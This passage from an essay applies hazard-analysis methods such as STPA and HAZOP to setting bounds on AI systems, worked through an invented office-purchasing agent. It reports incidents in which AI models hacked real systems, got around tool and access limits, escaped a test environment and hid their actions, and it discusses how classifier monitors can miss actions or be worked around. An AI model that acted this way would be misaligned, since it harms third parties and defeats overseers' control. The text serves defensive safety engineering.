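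The possible losses include death and injury, but also loss of privacy, money and creative diversity. The unsafe control actions fall into three groups:

- A controller malfunctions, as when the pump releases too little insulin.
- Someone makes a poor design decision or misuses the system. Developers might choose the wrong threshold for a filter that blocks harmful prompts.
- People fail to communicate or coordinate, so that developers work from the wrong safety requirements.

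Chambers's five rows all concern parts of the vehicle, so the last group has no obvious place in them. HILLS comes closer to covering that group because its nodes include labeling and other human work.

The filter threshold is a rare case where the analysis examines a numerical limit directly. It treats setting the threshold as a potentially unsafe action and identifies who takes it and what could go wrong. To choose the value, developers would still have to test how many harmful prompts the filter lets through and how many harmless ones it blocks at each setting.

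Rismani and colleagues checked their analyses against the literature and with experts, and four people tried an early draft of the guideline. This is reasonable evidence that people can apply STPA to AI, but the researchers did not measure what share of the hazards STPA found or compare it with HAZOP.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, by Simon Mylius, applies the method to the most advanced AI models. Developers of these models publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and measures to take when a model reaches them. Mylius notes that in these frameworks the developers mention identifying hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but mention no systematic method. He proposes using STPA to check for hazards those efforts have missed, alongside the existing thresholds and tests.

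The best practical evidence Mylius cites comes from ordinary software. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of a service's reliability. They found defects, and knowing about them earlier would probably have let the company prevent at least four major incidents.

Mylius derives constraints by inverting hazards. If the hazard at the mammography clinic were that the X-ray fires while the robot is moving, the constraint would be that it must not do so. That constraint needs no numerical limit, but a constraint on how quickly the robot must stop after a patient says "stop" would need one.

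## Whether deviation analysis could set bounds for AI behavior

The studies of robots, vehicles and vision systems used guide words mostly to find hazards. Most of their numbers came from separate tests and calculations, as they do in a process plant. What remains uncertain is whether AI systems have the features that let engineers get from a deviation to a limit. The argument that they do needs six premises:

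1. People can write down what the system should do.
2. The intended behavior has parameters that someone can measure.
3. Guide words lead a team to the harmful deviations.
4. Someone can determine how far a deviation can go before the harm becomes unacceptable.
5. An independent safeguard can act before that point.
6. The system does not adapt to the limit.

If all six conditions hold, a team can derive a bound for an AI system much as engineers derived the levels on the British fuel tank. If one fails, the team may still get something useful, such as a ban instead of a numerical limit.

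### An agent that buys office supplies

An invented example comes close to meeting all six. A company has an AI agent that buys supplies. For each request a manager has approved, the agent should buy the item once, from a supplier on the company's list, for at most $500 and within one working day. It should then have the item sent to the office and record the purchase.

Applying "more" to the number of orders gives an obvious deviation. The agent might mistake a slow confirmation for a failed payment and order the same chair again and again. Suppose the company can tolerate a loss of $10,000, and it takes 30 minutes for someone to notice the problem and stop the agent. In the worst case, every order in that time is a mistake and the company loses the full price:

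$10,000 ÷ $500 = 20 orders per half hour

The payment program should therefore refuse an order if the agent has already placed 20 in the previous 30 minutes. If the count instead restarted at 9:30, the agent could place 20 orders at 9:29 and 20 more a minute later.

If detection takes a day, the cap is 20 orders a day, compared with up to 960 a day under the half-hour cap. An office that needs 60 orders a day could not work under the daily cap, but it could check the orders more often or lower the maximum price to $166. It could also replace the order and price limits with a joint one, as in the invented reactor example, and stop the agent once it has spent $10,000 in a day. That would allow 200 orders at $50 each.

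The company knows how long a response takes and works out how fast the agent may go, whereas the engineers knew how fast the fuel tank filled and worked out where to put the alarm. The company can set the speed because an agent, unlike a runaway reaction, can be slowed down to suit the people supervising it.

The other guide words give more varied results:

| Guide word | Deviation | Response | Type of bound |
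|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent never orders an approved item | Alert a person after one working day | Number |
| More | The agent orders too often or pays too much | At most 20 orders per half hour and $500 per order | Number |
| Less | The goods are of lower quality than the employee needed | The employee inspects them on arrival | Neither |
| As well as | The agent buys the item and also starts a subscription | No recurring payments | Prohibition |
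| Part of | The agent pays but does not record the purchase | No payment until a record exists | Prohibition |
| Reverse | The agent returns goods that the office still needs | No access to the returns system | Prohibition |
| Other than | The agent pays a supplier that is not on the list | No payments to unlisted suppliers | Prohibition |
| Other than | The agent misunderstands the request and buys the wrong item | The employee confirms the item | Neither |

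None of the numbers came from a guide word. The company chose the $500, the working day and the $10,000, and it would have to time its staff to get the 30-minute figure.

The cap also limits losses from the deviations in the two rows without a bound. An agent that misunderstands every request can waste at most $10,000 before someone stops it, just as one relief valve can protect a vessel against several causes of high pressure. But the cap limits only spending, so it would not stop the agent from sending an employee's home address to a stranger along with an order for a $5 pen.

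### Writing down what the system should do

The purchasing agent's design intent is easy to describe because the agent has one job, but a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable design intent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

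The proposal in that paper, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects of an AI system are acceptable. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The *verifier* produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Either result holds only as far as the world model is accurate.

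Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. At level 2, developers write the specification in ordinary language and an AI system interprets it. At level 3, people write formal rules by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to express. The purchasing agent's cap belongs at level 3 because it can be written as a formal rule that the number of orders in the previous 30 minutes never exceeds 20.

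Specifying the whole system in its setting, instead of the model alone, partly addresses the problem of the chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for an automated vehicle even when they cannot define correct behavior for its object-recognition component. *AI safety*, a briefing for the British parliament (Rough, 2026), cites researchers who also emphasize that safety depends on where and how people use a system. A company can't write a full design intent for a general-purpose model, but it can write one for a system that gives the model a company credit card and a list of suppliers. For a chatbot that answers any question from anyone, it can still write only a few narrow rules.

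Deviation analysis could help find what a specification leaves out. A proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify. If the company had specified the cap but forgotten about subscriptions, a verifier could correctly prove that the agent met its specification while the agent signed up for one subscription after another. Working through the guide words gives the people writing the specification a list of candidate rules. In the purchasing example, each prohibition in the table could become a rule.

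A team could also apply guide words to the world model. The payment program can enforce the cap of 20 orders without any information about the outside world. But the $10,000 limit on the company's losses depends on suppliers charging the price they display, and charging it only once, and on someone noticing within 30 minutes. Applying "more" to the price would lead the team to consider delivery charges. If a supplier added $200 to each order, 20 orders would cost $14,000.

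Such assumptions matter a great deal over a long period. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of 0.1% per step and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

It is reasonable to assume that people can write down the intended behavior of a narrow system, and deviation analysis makes gaps in that description less likely. The analysis does not supply the proof or the numbers in the rules.

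### Finding something to measure

Orders have a count and a price, but a false statement has no comparable measure, since it can look exactly like a true one. Developers can still measure how often a model makes false statements by asking it questions whose answers they know.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, uses a test called AA-Omniscience for this. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm counts how often the model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know.

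A company could use such a rate to decide whether to release or buy a model. Suppose the purchasing agent cannot work out which spare part fits in 20 requests a month. It would order the wrong part about 12 times a month with a model that guesses 60% of the time, and about once with a model that guesses 5% of the time. If the company can accept two wrong parts a month, the highest acceptable rate is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. This assumes that the agent guesses as often about spare parts as it does on the test questions, which the company would have to check.

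The same rate could not serve as a trip. A trip needs a measurement taken while the system is running, but the testers can calculate the rate only because they already have the right answers. If the company had a list of which part fits each machine, it would use the list instead of asking the agent. The rate also describes many answers together, so no one can use it to determine whether a particular answer is a guess. A second program could flag suspicious answers one at a time, but that would be a yes-or-no check with its own errors.

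Even as a release criterion, the rate needs some care:

- A combined score can hide it. Avoiding guesses counts for only 5% of Artificial Analysis' overall index. A model could therefore guess often and still rank highly if it did well on the other tests.
- The test changes. For the version of the index that it released in October 2026, the firm removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected others. A limit of 10% on the old questions may be stricter or looser on the new ones.
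- The models change too. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's improvement partly to fewer hallucinations, so a result for one version says little about the next.

The quantities a company can measure while an AI system is running tend to be simple, such as money spent, messages sent, files deleted or websites contacted. They are useful for trips because a program can count them without judging whether the AI system was right, but they cover only the harms that show up in these counts.

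### Reaching the harmful deviations

Recent incidents give some idea of which deviations matter in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts unintended actions by the company's Claude models into four groups: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal.

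All four are deviations of kind. The only reasonable limit on how many sensitive forms a model may wrongly submit would be zero.

The guide word "as well as" fits the submitted form if the model sent it in addition to doing its task. But nothing in the words "as well as" suggests a form on a website, and a critic could object, as Esso's expert witness did after Longford, that such a deviation is easy to see afterwards.

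The team would not have needed to think of that particular form, though. They would only have needed to ask what else a model with live internet access could do, and to recognize that it could submit forms on real websites. A ban on submitting forms would then have covered this one. A prohibition can therefore require less foresight than a numerical limit, since the engineers had to know about the stuck valve and how fast it heated the mixture to set the trip on the invented reactor.

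Another group of incidents closely resembles the chemical accident in Kansas, where a driver delivered the right acid into the wrong tank. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Hacking was part of the exercise, so Claude hacked real targets. The guide word "other than", applied to the destination of the model's network traffic, describes this deviation. The natural safeguard is a connection that cannot reach anything outside the simulation.

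Besides the wrong connection, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists two other causes: motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task. Applying guide words to network connections would not have revealed these two causes. A secure barrier would still have prevented the break-ins, however the models reasoned.

Once a team has found a hazard, it has to turn it into a requirement that someone can build. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, demonstrate one way of doing this with an app that recommends hiking trails. They used STPA, with OpenAI's GPT-4o suggesting much of the content:

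1. They listed 20 groups of people and organizations that the app could affect, and 145 losses these groups could suffer.
2. They identified 1,159 hazards that could lead to the losses, and merged them into 50. Analyzing all the losses with the model took a few minutes and cost less than $2.
3. Each inverted hazard gives a constraint, which needs at least one controller to enforce it. This may be a program, a person or a procedure. Hong and colleagues explored controllers for three of the 50 hazards.
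4. They asked how a controller could itself go wrong, for example by acting too late, and revised the design.

One hazard was that the app had no dashboard for monitoring its performance. The first design only added a dashboard. When Hong and colleagues reviewed that design, they noticed that nothing ensured anyone would look at the dashboard, or keep looking after too many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false ones, and a monthly meeting with the person responsible. Reviewing its safeguards in the same way would improve the purchasing agent. If the payment program checks each supplier against a list, the company also has to decide who removes bankrupt suppliers.

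The example also shows why a constraint may not yet be a usable bound. Another hazard was that the app might recommend trails in hazardous conditions. Inverting it gives "the app does not recommend trails in hazardous conditions", but a programmer would still need to know which wind speed or fire warning counts as hazardous. The design for the dashboard alerts also gives no threshold for "any performance issues or anomalies". Some of the hazards, such as the missing dashboard, are only the absence of a solution, so inverting them adds nothing.

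Hong and colleagues present a single example and did not test whether the safeguards would work or check which hazards they had missed. The count of 1,159 hazards does not show that the list is complete, just as the longest robot worksheets did not contain the most hazards. Guide words can describe the deviations in the 2026 incidents, and a team could plausibly have found several of them in advance. The number it would have missed is unknown, as it is for process plants.

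### Deciding how much harm is too much

Engineers can test the strength of a pressure vessel, but the purchasing agent's $10,000 limit is a decision. The company can make that decision alone because it would bear the loss. It could not set a limit alone if the harm would fall on other people.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, addresses this problem for the most advanced AI. It lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements, and the first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The committee wants the government to make the final decisions on which risks society should accept, and to answer to Parliament for them. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly want safety specifications to reflect criteria that society has chosen, ideally through collective deliberation.

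Agreement may be difficult. Rough reports continuing disputes about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. But process plants depend on similar decisions. Somebody had to choose the liquefied gas plant's target of one fatal accident in 10,000 years. The missing definitions for AI also need to be chosen, and their absence doesn't show that deviation analysis is unsuitable.

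A target frequency is useful only if someone can estimate the actual one. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) describes the usual way to calculate risk, in which analysts list every possible harmful event, multiply each event's yearly frequency by its consequence, and add up the results. Gutfraind and Bier consider this impractical for systems built on large language models, because the systems are new and complex and because attackers adapt to defenses. They recommend strategies that do not depend on probabilities, and mention HAZOP as one way to find risks.

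Testing can supply some frequencies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models were switched off, so the figure applies to this model under those conditions and not to what customers would experience.

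Showing that such actions are rare would take far more runs. If all 43 had gone well, the institute could have ruled out only a rate above about 7% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, ruling out a rate above one in *N* at that confidence takes about 3*N* runs without a failure, so a target of one in 10,000 would need about 30,000. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues write that after a million miles without a test driver intervening, an automated vehicle's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the same rule, the upper limit on that rate at 95% confidence would be three in a million miles. They stress that the result may no longer hold if conditions change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive around such vehicles.

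The cap on the purchasing agent avoids much of this difficulty because the calculation doesn't depend on how often the agent malfunctions. Each incident costs at most $10,000. The yearly loss does depend on frequency, and one incident a month would cost up to $120,000 a year. But the company would soon notice that, and each loss is small enough that it can learn from experience and lower the cap.

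A bound can't be set by learning from events if even one event is unacceptable, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. In that case the bound has to be a prohibition. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of DNA synthesizers that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. People still have to decide which pathogens to list, but they don't have to estimate how often someone will request them.

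### Stopping the system in time

The payment program acts before the agent exceeds its cap. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a comparable safeguard for deviations in the kind of action. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, checks the model's actions before its software tool carries them out. If the classifier detects a forbidden action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The equivalent in a process plant would be a trip (an automatic shutdown) with an alarm.

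Detection after the event can be much slower. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done, for break-ins during cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. The search missed some transcripts, and the company did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August 2026. If the purchasing company took seven months to notice a malfunction, its cap would be 20 orders in seven months.

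The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The search could only establish what had already happened.

Slow detection is sometimes adequate. If a model gradually gets worse at choosing suppliers, a monthly review may catch the decline early enough. It is unclear whether dangerous AI failures generally develop slowly enough to give a warning. Until there is evidence that they do, a cautious designer would rely on safeguards that act before the harmful step and use later reviews to improve those safeguards.

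The safeguard also has to be independent of the system. The payment program meets this requirement well because it is ordinary software that counts orders, and the agent's misunderstandings do not affect the count. A classifier built from a similar AI model is less independent because it and the agent may both fail to recognize the same harmful action, as Chambers feared for the factory vehicle's anomaly detection. The same concern applies when Claude reviews transcripts of Claude.

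AI safeguards may also have to act far more often than those in a plant. In the LOPA examples, a cause occurred about once in ten years, so a trip that failed one time in a hundred would allow an accident about once in 1,000 years. Suppose an AI model attempts a forbidden action in one of every 1,000 tasks, and the classifier misses one attempt in a hundred. The model then succeeds once in 100,000 tasks, or ten times a day if customers give it a million tasks a day. A failure probability that is acceptable for a pressure trip can therefore be too high for a popular AI service, unless each failure does little harm or further safeguards follow.

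### When the system works around its limit

Unlike steam at a relief valve, an AI system trying to complete a task may look for a way past whatever prevents it. In a small example, Claude used link-shortening services to get around the limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Rough describes a more serious case, in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done.

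Dalrymple and colleagues use Goodhart's law to explain the general problem. The law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A quantity may track harm well in normal use but stop doing so when a capable system optimizes for it. Steam flow at the Torrance refinery stopped tracking the pressure difference even though nothing there was optimizing. A system that searches for solutions is more likely to find cases where the measure fails, and it can do so without intending to deceive. If an employee asks the purchasing agent for a $2,000 desk, it might try to help by splitting the purchase into four payments of $500.

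This premise therefore fails for some current systems. A designer can still make a bound hold in several ways:

- **Enforce it outside the system.** An instruction to the agent to place no more than 20 orders relies on the agent. A payment program that refuses the 21st does not, provided the agent cannot change the program or use another means of payment.
- **Limit the harm directly.** A cap on total spending still works if the agent splits its orders, while a limit on the price of each order does not.
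- **Use a broader ban.** Dalrymple and colleagues describe rules that are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. Testing models without any live internet access is an example. The UK AI Security Institute used to enable access as standard in its cyber tests but, according to Anthropic, no longer does. Such a ban also rules out harmless browsing, but leaves fewer gaps than a list of forbidden websites.
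- **Make checks unpredictable.** Gutfraind and Bier advise designers to treat language models as possible adversaries, and include randomization among the strategies they suggest. If an auditor inspects a random 10% of purchases, the chance that 20 improper ones all escape inspection is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

None of these is certain to work. The testers in the cybersecurity incidents believed they had externally enforced a ban on internet access, but a configuration error had removed it. Like a safety trip in a process plant, such a ban needs regular testing because it can fail unnoticed.

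Workarounds also expose a weakness in the analysis. A HAZOP team looks for ways the system could leave its intended range, but an agent that splits a purchase stays within the limit on each order. The team can address this by treating the limit as a separate node. Its design intent might be that every purchase counts toward the cap, at its full price and at the time of the order. With "part of", the team could then identify purchases that do not count because the agent asked the supplier to send an invoice. "Less" could point to a low first payment followed by larger installments, and "other than" to a second agent that places the order for the first. In each case, the number of orders under the first agent's cap stays at 20 or below. The company would have to route invoices, installments and other agents' orders through the same payment program before the cap could limit its loss to $10,000.
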